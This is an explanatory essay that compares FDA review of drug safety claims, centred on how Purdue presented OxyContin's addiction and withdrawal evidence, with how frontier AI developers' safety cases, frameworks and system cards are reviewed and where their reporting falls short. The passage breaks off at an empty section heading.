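# How Developer Safety Claims Can Pass Formal Review Yet Mislead

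## What formal review checks in drugs and in AI

A safety claim is a statement by a manufacturer or developer that a product's risk is low, reduced or controlled. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such claims for medicines. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, a looser mix of company boards, government institutes, outside evaluators and a few state and European authorities reviews them. A claim can satisfy reviewers in either field and still mislead doctors, patients or users.

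The painkiller OxyContin is an unusually well-documented case. In October 1995 an FDA medical reviewer wrote of it, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." Over the next five and a half years, staff of its manufacturer, Purdue, nevertheless told some doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids. Purdue admitted this in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) that it signed with federal prosecutors in Virginia.

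OxyContin sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000, according to Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), an FDA-commissioned report by five outside experts. Research suggests that the drug's marketing and use helped start and speed up the American overdose crisis. In 2021, more than 80,000 people in the country died of overdoses involving illicit or prescription opioids. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al* (2007), Chief Judge James Jones accepted the company's guilty plea to misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead, along with $600 million in sanctions. Legal settlements have since made public more than two million documents from Purdue and other drug companies, an archive with no equivalent for any AI developer. Outsiders can use it to compare what Purdue knew with what it told reviewers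 and doctors.

### How a drug wins approval

Opioids relieve pain, but they can also produce euphoria, and repeated use can lead to dependence and addiction. FDA testified in 2002 that oxycodone, the active ingredient of OxyContin, has an addiction potential similar to morphine's. OxyContin is an extended-release tablet, which delivers the drug slowly over many hours. In one of Purdue's studies, some patients took a 10 mg OxyContin tablet every twelve hours, and others took 5 mg of immediate-release oxycodone every six. The daily dose was the same, but each OxyContin tablet held twice as much drug as a 5 mg dose, and anyone who crushed the tablet could get it all at once.

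Section 505(a) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) prohibits putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The manufacturer produces nearly all the evidence for that application. After laboratory and animal tests, it notifies FDA that it wants to test the drug in people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually run in three phases with growing numbers of participants, testing mainly safety at first and later both safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer designs the trials, often after consulting FDA, then runs them and files the results in a New Drug Application. FDA staff decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed indication (the patients and condition it is meant for), whether the manufacturing is sound, and whether the label, the official prescribing text, is truthful and not misleading.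 They may ask a committee of independent experts for advice.

The legal standard for a drug's effectiveness is "substantial evidence". The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. Under FDA's regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease (such as back pain that would have eased anyway), the placebo effect and biased observation.

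The amount of evidence that counts as "substantial" has changed, although the statute's wording has not. FDA long read that wording as calling for two pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial with confirmatory evidence could be enough. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that two senior FDA officials had announced that one trial would become the default in most cases, and that former officials were concerned about how the agency had developed the policy. In June, FDA issued a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how manufacturers can rely on a single trial but is not binding. Two drugs can therefore both have met the standard with rather different amounts of evidence.

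Safety is judged differently because every drug can do harm, so no trial could show that a drug is safe in the everyday sense. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the test as an informed judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended population, under the conditions of use in the label. The guidance lists factors that may justify serious risks, such as a large benefit in a grave disease or a group of patients for whom the drug does more good than it would in general use. It also allows for some uncertainty that remains at approval, such as how often rare harms occur or whether the drug keeps working in long-term use. For controlled substances such as opioids, FDA now also weighs misuse and accidental exposure, including among people who were never prescribed the drug.

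Approval does not normally require a manufacturer to show that its drug is safer or more effective than those already on sale, and Purdue did not try to show this for OxyContin. Its clinical studies showed that OxyContin taken every twelve hours was as safe and effective as immediate-release oxycodone taken every six. The application contained no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other pain medicines. The reviewer's refusal to allow a "better" claim fitted these results. FDA had sound evidence that the drug was about as good as the old one, but doctors heard claims about addiction and abuse that nobody had studied.

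### Safety cases, system cards and thresholds

The safety case is AI's closest equivalent to a drug application. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failure can kill. A safety case has four parts. The objective is the main safety claim, the argument explains why that claim holds, the evidence supports the argument, and the scope sets the conditions under which they apply. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug law puts it on the manufacturer.

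Suppose a developer wants to offer a model on a public chat page. It claims that the release will not give untrained people meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen. It argues that the model's answers add little to what a search engine finds, and that a filter stops most of the dangerous answers. As evidence for the first point, it asked 30 volunteers to write laboratory plans with the model and another 30 to do so with only a search engine, and biologists graded the two sets as equally poor. For the second, it sent 100 dangerous requests in English, and the filter stopped 98. The scope of the claim is the chat page, with the filter on, for six months. A reviewer can question any part of this case, for example by asking whether the volunteers were good at using the model or who wrote the 100 requests.

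The argument is the part of a safety case that developers can most easily leave underdeveloped. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and a report from outside testers. None of these measures a probability that small, so the case depends on the reasoning that connects the evidence to the objective. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not call it sufficient. They also report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners think it does.

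The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also argue, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" and dropped much of the practice. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are one step among many. AI safety cases rely heavily on tests in which the finished model did nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to what their field calls "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They grant that the AI researchers' evaluation methods are rigorous. Their objection is strongest when a case rests on tests alone, as the invented one above does.

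Two other terms come from safety frameworks, the policies in which a company sets out how it will manage the risks of all its frontier models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a filter on a model's answers or a tablet that resists crushing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this narrow sense, which excludes accepting a risk or passing it to someone else. An if-then rule links a threshold to a mitigation. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a pathogen, then its filter must stop a stated share of such requests before the model is released.

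In practice the rules are seldom that exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The scores involve judgement, and they grade written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its document promises. But an outside reviewer who has only the document cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that the developer never measurably defined.

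A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and mitigations. "Model card" is the older and often shorter form. A system card can list test results and leave readers to interpret them, whereas a safety case has to explain why the results are enough. The nearest equivalent in medicine is the drug label, though no authority approves the wording of a system card as FDA does for a label.

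### Who reviews AI safety claims at the end of 2026

Most review still happens inside the company. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board of directors receives the result. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, few had documented strong internal checks. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

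Government institutes provide a second check. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since written templates for them. It also tests some models before release, by agreement with the developers, but has no power to stop a launch. Private evaluators do similar work at a developer's invitation or for a fee. Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December 2026 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

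The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU AI Office. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and let the European Commission fine providers from August 2026. It does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model.

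California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because the developer writes the standard against which the state can fine it, it has an incentive to write a vague framework, which is harder to break than a precise one.

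New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

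New York's system for overseeing AI is new. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of failures that users never hear about. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely.

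The main difference from medicine is that United States law licenses drugs before sale but, so far, licenses no frontier model. A manufacturer may not sell a drug if FDA finds its application inadequate, whereas an AI developer may release a model even if an outside evaluator finds its safety case inadequate, subject to whatever the developer has promised in its own framework. Drug reviewers also agree on what makes a good test. FDA's regulation lists the features of a well-controlled study, which developed over years and which the scientific community recognises. Ziosi and colleagues find no such stable scientific consensus for frontier AI, where systems change quickly and most existing risk standards predate them. FDA approved OxyContin under the stricter drug system, so licensing alone would not protect AI users from misleading claims.

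### Four ways a claim can mislead

Under American law, a drug is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading "in any particular". Labeling includes brochures and article reprints as well as the prescribing text. A court must consider what the wording or design suggests and whether the manufacturer left out material facts about the consequences of customary use, so labeling can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. It helps reviewers to separate four ways of misleading, because each calls for a different check. A single sentence may mislead in more than one way, and how it misleads may change between the application and the doctor's office.

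A claim may be false. Purdue taught its sales representatives, and told some doctors, that the oxycodone in an OxyContin tablet was harder to extract for injection. In its own study, the company had extracted about 68% of the drug from a 10 mg tablet by crushing it, stirring it in water and drawing the liquid through cotton into a syringe. In the invented safety case, the developer would be making a false claim if it reported that the filter stopped 98 requests in 100 when it had stopped only 60 in a later internal run. Reviewers can catch such a falsehood only if they see the internal results, because the published sentence doesn't reveal it.

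Other claims are untested, meaning nobody has done a study that could support or refute them. "Less addictive than other opioids" was untested when Purdue's staff first used it. Such a claim may turn out to be true, but reviewers can't tell that it is untested by checking the quality of the submitted studies, since none of them bears on it. They have to go through the wording sentence by sentence and ask which study supports each one. An AI developer would be making an untested claim if it called its model harder to misuse than rival models without running the same tests on them.

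Other claims are true only under the conditions tested. OxyContin released its drug slowly in patients who swallowed the tablet whole, but a person who crushed it got something close to a large immediate-release dose. The label warned patients not to crush the tablets because a potentially toxic amount could be released quickly, and Brillient cites a finding by federal auditors that this warning may have alerted some people to a way of misusing the drug. Similarly, the invented filter's figure of 98 in 100 holds for single requests in English. It doesn't cover requests in Hausa, or a question that a user splits over ten harmless-looking messages. To assess such claims, the reviewer needs a description of real use to compare with the description of the test.

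The hardest misleading claims to catch are true ones that people take to mean more than they say. In 2010 FDA approved a new OxyContin tablet that resists crushing, and it later allowed the label to describe the product as abuse-deterrent. The tablet was harder to snort or inject, but it could still cause addiction in someone who swallowed it as prescribed. In 2020 FDA's advisers discussed prescribers who took "abuse-deterrent" to mean a safe opioid, and whether to drop the term. A statement that a model falls below its developer's threshold for biological risk can mislead in the same way, because a customer may think the model is safe in general, including for uses unrelated to biology. Checking the evidence won't reveal this problem, because the evidence supports the claim as worded. Reviewers would have to ask readers what they took the claim to mean.

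## When the maker selects and reports the evidence

The manufacturer of a drug or the developer of an AI model makes most of the decisions about which studies to run, which observations to write down, what to call them and which results to publish. These decisions come before the review, so even a reviewer who checks the finished report carefully may miss what the maker left out.

Outsiders can rarely compare a report with the records behind it. They can for one OxyContin trial, because Purdue admitted the trial's history in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Participants in the trial had osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, and took low doses of the drug. The later dispute was over how many of them had withdrawal symptoms when they stopped.

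### How 28 patients with symptoms became none with withdrawal

People who take an opioid regularly can become physically dependent on it, so that stopping suddenly makes them restless, anxious, sleepless or sick. Doctors usually try to prevent this by tapering, or lowering the dose in steps. The osteoarthritis trial included planned breaks, or "respite periods", in which patients took no OxyContin, which let investigators observe the effects of stopping.

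The long-term part of the trial began with 106 patients. Thirty-two left because of various adverse events, and only 38 remained at 12 months. Patients who tolerate a drug badly are more likely to leave, so those still in the trial for the later breaks were probably not typical of those who started.

In January 1997 Purdue sent the FDA the final study report, which recorded that 28 patients (26%) had symptoms during at least one planned break. The most common were nervousness, insomnia, nausea, pain, anxiety, depression and diarrhoea. The report also stated that no investigator "reported 'withdrawal syndrome' as an adverse experience" during the breaks. Both statements could be true because of how trials count side effects.

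Suppose a doctor in a drug trial notes that a patient has been nervous and sleeping badly since stopping the tablets. If staff code the note as "nervousness" and "insomnia", they count the patient under those two symptoms but not under withdrawal syndrome. The withdrawal count rises only when a doctor records that diagnosis. If every doctor recorded only the symptoms, the count would be zero even if every patient in the trial went through withdrawal.

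The zero therefore counted how often investigators had used a term. It couldn't measure how many patients had withdrawal. The figure of 28 couldn't either, because when someone with osteoarthritis stops a painkiller, the pain comes back, and pain, like withdrawal, makes people anxious and sleepless. Investigators could have better distinguished withdrawal from returning pain by using the same checklist of withdrawal signs for every patient, or by comparing patients who stopped abruptly with others who tapered.

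In February 1999 a British affiliate of Purdue sent the company an analysis of this trial and another. Its staff had found eight osteoarthritis patients in this trial whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal, and eleven such patients in the other, one of whom needed treatment. They warned that their count could be too high, since returning pain might explain many of the symptoms. They still called withdrawal a concern and thought it "safer to over report, than under report this potential problem". They did not expect dependence to cause clinical trouble as long as patients did not stop abruptly.

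Thirteen months later a medical journal published an article that Purdue staff had helped draft about the osteoarthritis trial. It described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms outside the planned breaks, after abruptly stopping doses of 60 or 70 mg a day. One spent time in hospital, and the other had run out of tablets. For the planned breaks, the article repeated that no patient had reported withdrawal syndrome. It then went further than the report to FDA, as quoted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, by saying this absence indicated that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering if their condition warranted it. The British analysts had been reassuring only on the condition that patients did not stop abruptly, but the article told doctors that many patients could do so.

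The article also named only the complaints that more than 10% of patients had during the breaks, which were nervousness (nine patients) and insomnia (eight). Withdrawal takes different forms in different people, so coding it as several complaints makes each one more likely to fall below such a cut-off. FDA had at least received the total of 28 patients with symptoms, but the article's statements on withdrawal did not include it.

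In May 2000, less than two months after publication, Purdue's medical department reported a call from a patient who could not stop taking 10 mg every twelve hours without withdrawal symptoms. The article had called it acceptable to stop abruptly at any dose below three times that amount. The department had received at least three such calls in two days.

Purdue staff received another review in February 2001. The reviewer had read the comments on all enrolled patients and listed eleven whose complaints during the breaks suggested possible withdrawal. In March an employee emailed a supervisor to ask whether to write up the data or hold them back, since they might "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against writing them up for now. Nobody wrote them up, and the company kept giving its sales force copies of the original article.

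| Date | Basis of the count | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | Any symptom recorded during a planned break | 28 |
| January 1997, repeated March 2000 | "Withdrawal syndrome" reported during a planned break | 0 |
| February 1999 | Symptoms possibly related to withdrawal, according to the British affiliate | 8 |
| February 2001 | Comments pointing to possible withdrawal during a planned break | 11 |

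All four numbers come from the same trial. Nobody can now say how many patients had withdrawal, and some of the eleven may instead have had their pain return. But eleven possible cases among 106 patients on low doses are too many to support advice that such patients can stop without tapering. The article's sentence about the planned breaks was accurate as worded, but its readers could not have known how little it showed.

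### The journal's refusal to retract

The article is still in the medical literature. On July 29, 2026, eight clinicians and researchers asked *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as the journal is now called, to retract it (Kolodny, 2026). They included Kolodny, a physician who directs an opioid policy group at Brandeis University, and two of the article's coauthors, Roy Fleischmann and Barry Bockow.

The petitioners argued that Purdue had withheld evidence that made the article's conclusions unreliable. They wrote that editors, peer reviewers and readers were entitled to assume that the authors had reported all the relevant safety information. They also said the article's advice on stopping the drug conflicted with guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and could lead to severe withdrawal if doctors followed it. They cited guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which allow retraction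 when there is clear evidence that misrepresentation has made findings unreliable. They asked the journal to publish a formal correction if it would not retract the article.

The journal refused, according to Retraction Watch's August report, *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'*. The journal had already turned down two requests from Kolodny in late 2025. A spokesperson said the journal had seen no evidence of fabrication or falsification in the paper. She also said two coauthors, one of whom had signed the petition, did not agree with retraction. An editor told Kolodny by email that the journal could not move forward unless all the surviving coauthors agreed.

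Fleischmann was the coauthor who had changed his mind. He had earlier told Kolodny that he had testified to a grand jury that he was "not provided with all the relevant information" he needed to write the article correctly. He told Retraction Watch that he had signed the petition in haste, and that when he read the article more closely, he found that it was fully accurate and discussed dependence.

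The petition wrongly treats the February 2001 review as something Purdue knew when the article was published. The review came eleven months later. The petition also omits the British analysts' caution about returning pain. The petitioners' main point still holds, because Purdue had the list of eight possible cases a year before the article appeared.

The journal's first reason doesn't address that point, because an article can contain no false numbers and still draw a conclusion that the full data would not support. Requiring every surviving coauthor to agree gives each of them a veto, including any who never saw the full data or who worked for the manufacturer, as one of this article's authors did. Neither reason explains why the journal could not add a correction. Other papers have cited the article 247 times, and the petitioners found it in at least two clinical guidelines.

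### Patterns in 503 company documents

One trial can't show how common such reporting was. *Issues arising from the study design, conduct, and promotion of clinical trials* (Gac, Yakubi and Apollonio, 2023) examined 503 documents, totaling more than 62,000 pages, that had become public in January 2020 through Oklahoma's lawsuit against opioid manufacturers. It highlighted enriched trials, ghostwriting and overstated findings.

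An enriched trial randomises only patients who have already tolerated a drug and responded to it. Gac and colleagues found elements of this design in three Johnson & Johnson-funded trials of a fentanyl patch. All three took only patients who had already been using oral opioids for at least six weeks or six months, and excluded people with a history of substance abuse. One trial also included 103 patients from another, although it was described as excluding recent trial participants. In 2004 the FDA warned the company that these studies did not substantiate its claims about the patch's effectiveness. The company disagreed but stopped using 62 promotional items.

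The evidence of ghostwriting includes a 2009 table in which Johnson & Johnson tracked twelve manuscripts on its opioid tapentadol. For seven of them, the company had designed the study, written the paper, or both before sending the manuscript to its listed authors. One outline was ready even though its intended author had dropped out and the company had not yet confirmed a replacement.

Emails from 2012 show how a doubtful statement could survive such a process. A draft paper on tapentadol suggested one of the drug's mechanisms might make it less addictive. One coauthor called the hypothesis "weak in my view", and the lead author admitted he didn't fully understand it either. They decided to leave it in and see how reviewers would react. The published version kept the suggestion and supported it with studies of two antidepressants, neither of which carries an opioid-like risk of addiction.

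Papers also overstated earlier findings when citing them. In 1996 the pain specialist Russell Portenoy reviewed the use of opioids for long-term pain outside cancer. He concluded that the data did not support dogmatic positions and that controlled trials of long-term treatment were needed. A later paper on one of the fentanyl trials cited this review as having confirmed that opioids work for such pain and that fears of addiction "were not justified", so a doctor who read only the newer paper would have thought the question settled.

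Gac and colleagues chose documents that illustrated the practices, starting from a court judgment and a witness declaration that already criticised the industry, so their study can show that the practices occurred but not how often. The Oklahoma Supreme Court later overturned the judgment, holding that the state's public nuisance law did not cover the problem, but this did not affect the documents.

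### Choices behind an AI test result

An AI developer has many of the same choices, and a few that a drug manufacturer lacks. It picks the tests and the version of the model to run them on. It also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. A model may score much higher if testers let it use software tools, give it more time to reason or try many different prompts. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can therefore mean that the model lacks them or that the testers didn't try very hard. Developers usually want high scores because they help sell a model, but on these tests they have a reason to prefer low scores, which can let them release the model with fewer safeguards.

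A developer's choice of test format can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3. One test asked models to find faults in virology laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version had probably become too easy to tell the two models apart, so OpenAI's readers saw no progress in an ability where progress matters for safety.

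Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the easier version for that reason. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test in the same report. But a result can mislead people even when no one intends it to, so a reviewer still needs the details of the test.

Leaving out a comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The comparison is rough for one of the tests because the experts had taken a harder version.

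### What system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues also scored the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports and Anthropic's Claude 4 report against a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Its three lead authors based it on shortcomings they had seen in earlier reports and revised it after outside reviewers commented. Two analysts independently judged most of the tests, and the companies' safety teams could object to the results.

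Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but the companies wrote them before the checklist existed and have since released several generations of models.

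*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less depth, scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each disclosed about its main model. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The previous year's average was 58, but the two are hard to compare because only nine indicators stayed the same.

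The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published evidence on how well their mitigations worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will get an inflated score. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about ability than risk because results on ability help sell a model, while results on risk could expose the company to lawsuits.

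*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. The researchers graded how fully each covered seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The comparison somewhat favours the outsiders because the researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for these topics. The search would miss an outside study that ignored a topic, whereas a developer's report that ignored it scored 0.

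The decline in reporting over time is harder to excuse. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for three early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Companies had shown that they could report environmental cost, yet this reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One of the ten people interviewed said of environmental reporting that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that firms often ran evaluations only if they helped the business or regulation required them. Some gaps are more innocent, because researchers still lack good ways to measure topics such as privacy.

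The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement. The gap was widest for results developers reported about their own models. Some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them into the database, so the figure may overstate how much the original reports left out.

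The same audit found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers have no second measurement to compare them with. Where several organisations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Academic researchers are not much better at reporting their methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited academic papers that test AI models. Of the 524 papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 111 disclosed whether the researchers had switched that ability on. Smaller developers show a similar pattern to large ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

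These studies measure what is missing from published documents, but they can't show whether a developer ran a test, disliked the result and left it out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. The osteoarthritis case became clear only because prosecutors obtained the British analysis, the 2001 review and the email about bad press. Without such files from an AI developer, it would be wrong to treat every gap in a system card as concealment.

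### The case for developers' own reports

Developers can fairly reply that nobody knows their systems better. They know what went into the training data, which earlier versions misbehaved and which tests gave odd results. Reuel and Ghosh's team accept that only the developer can report with authority on some subjects, including where the data came from and the cost of training. Developers also have good reasons to keep some details private. A description of how a model could help in an attack might help an attacker, and a published test question may end up in the next model's training data. Reed and colleagues think readers would learn a lot from a single example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, and with little downside.

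Some companies also publish results that don't flatter them. Wan and colleagues report that several developers have said their models needed mitigations to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level, in effect admitting that the models would have been too dangerous to release without them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to non-public information and let it publish its findings without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This arrangement prevents a developer from blocking a report, but the evaluator still depends on what the developer chooses to show it.

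This reply is a good reason not to dismiss developers' reports altogether, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone. Purdue knew its drug better than anyone else, and its article also reported two patients with withdrawal symptoms, one of them in hospital. Readers could not tell from those two cases whether the company had others in its files, even if reporting them seemed candid. Similarly, an unfavourable result in a system card shows only that the developer published that result. A reader would need a list of every test the developer ran to judge whether it published the others.

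Medicine has a partial remedy in trial registration, which Congress began requiring in 1997. Gac and colleagues credit the requirement with making it harder for companies to hide unwelcome results. The STREAM checklist is a small step in that direction because it calls for developers to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote this down before testing. But registration would not have exposed the problem in the osteoarthritis study, because FDA already knew about the trial and had its final report. The evidence of withdrawal was in the comments on individual patients, and someone had to read those to find it. For an AI test, the equivalent of those comments would be the model's full answers and the rules for grading them.

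## How an untested sentence entered the OxyContin label

The disputed withdrawal figures came from a trial, but OxyContin's first label also made a reassuring claim about abuse that no study of the drug supported. It said, "Delayed absorption, as provided by OxyContin tablets, is believed to reduce the abuse liability ..." Abuse liability is how likely people are to take a drug for its psychological effects and become addicted to it.

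Purdue applied for approval of OxyContin around December 28, 1994, and the FDA approved it on December 12, 1995. Purdue later admitted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia that the application contained no clinical study to support the claim. The claim stayed in the label until July 2001, by which time Purdue had received about $2.8 billion from OxyContin sales.

### Why slow absorption seemed safer

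The theory behind the sentence is that a drug is more rewarding, and so more addictive, when it reaches the brain quickly. A tablet that releases its drug over twelve hours should then give less of a rush than one that releases it all at once. In answer to questions from the broadcaster Marketplace, Purdue Pharma (2017) listed six publications in support. Three were about the sedatives alprazolam, diazepam and oxazepam, and one of these compared slow- and fast-release alprazolam and concluded that the slow version had less abuse liability. A 1993 paper on opioids suggested that controlled-release versions "may have a lower potential for abuse" than other versions.

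Jenkins (2002), in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.*, told the Senate that FDA had also relied partly on the record of MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet that Purdue had sold for many years without significant reports of abuse. Jenkins, who headed FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the agency had believed that OxyContin would have less abuse potential because, "when taken properly", it would produce no immediate rush.

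Blood tests gave the theory modest support. The revised label, *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert*, compares OxyContin with the same daily dose of immediate-release oxycodone. OxyContin took longer to reach its peak level in the blood, 3.2 hours compared with 1.6, but the average peak was almost the same, at 15.1 nanograms per millilitre compared with 15.5. Larger tablets also produced higher peaks. After a single dose, the average peak was 10.6 for a 10 mg tablet and 39.3 for a 40 mg tablet, so someone seeking a stronger effect could get one by swallowing more.

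Crushing the tablet removes the delay the theory depends on. The person gets a large dose quickly, so the same reasoning predicts a higher abuse liability. A 1992 publication on Purdue's list made the general point that the faster a drug takes effect, the more addictive it is likely to be. The largest tablet at approval held 40 mg, as much as eight 5 mg doses. The sentence in the label did not change when FDA approved an 80 mg tablet in 1997 and a 160 mg tablet in 2000. The 160 mg tablet held as much as 32 of the 5 mg doses and stayed on the market for about a year.

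FDA knew before approval that crushing a tablet and injecting the contents could kill. According to Jenkins, the agency did not foresee that the practice would become widespread, and nobody else suggested it would. FDA's belief therefore depended on proper use, but the sentence in the label did not include this condition. In November 2000, Purdue staff added the words "when used properly for the management of pain" to the version for sales representatives. This made the claim more accurate but much less useful, because proper use excludes most of the behaviour that a doctor worried about abuse would want to know about, including crushing and injecting.

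### The limits in FDA's medical reviews

Around October 24, 1995, FDA completed two internal medical reviews with Purdue's assistance, one of safety and one of effectiveness. In the safety review, the medical officer who refused a "better" claim also wrote that blood levels suggested the opioid effects of OxyContin and immediate-release oxycodone "would be similar". Euphoria is one of those effects, so this finding fits poorly with the idea that OxyContin had a lower abuse liability.

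The effectiveness review found some evidence that certain patients might have milder short-term side effects on OxyContin, but not enough to call it superior to other products. It concluded that the drug had no significant advantage "beyond reduction in frequency of dosing". It also warned that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion."

FDA thus applied a stricter standard to claims about side effects than to claims about abuse. The reviewer refused a superiority claim on side effects even though Purdue had some evidence that they were milder, but the label included a favourable sentence about abuse when Purdue had no clinical study showing less of it. The wording may help explain this, because a statement of belief about "a drug" does not look like a claim that OxyContin is better than a rival.

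Some Purdue supervisors and employees saw the two reviews, but the reviews did not bind the company. The label that doctors received contained the sentence on abuse liability, and Purdue told its sales representatives to use that sentence to promote the drug. A doctor reading the label had no way to know that an FDA reviewer had advised against competitive promotion.

### The dispute over who wrote the sentence

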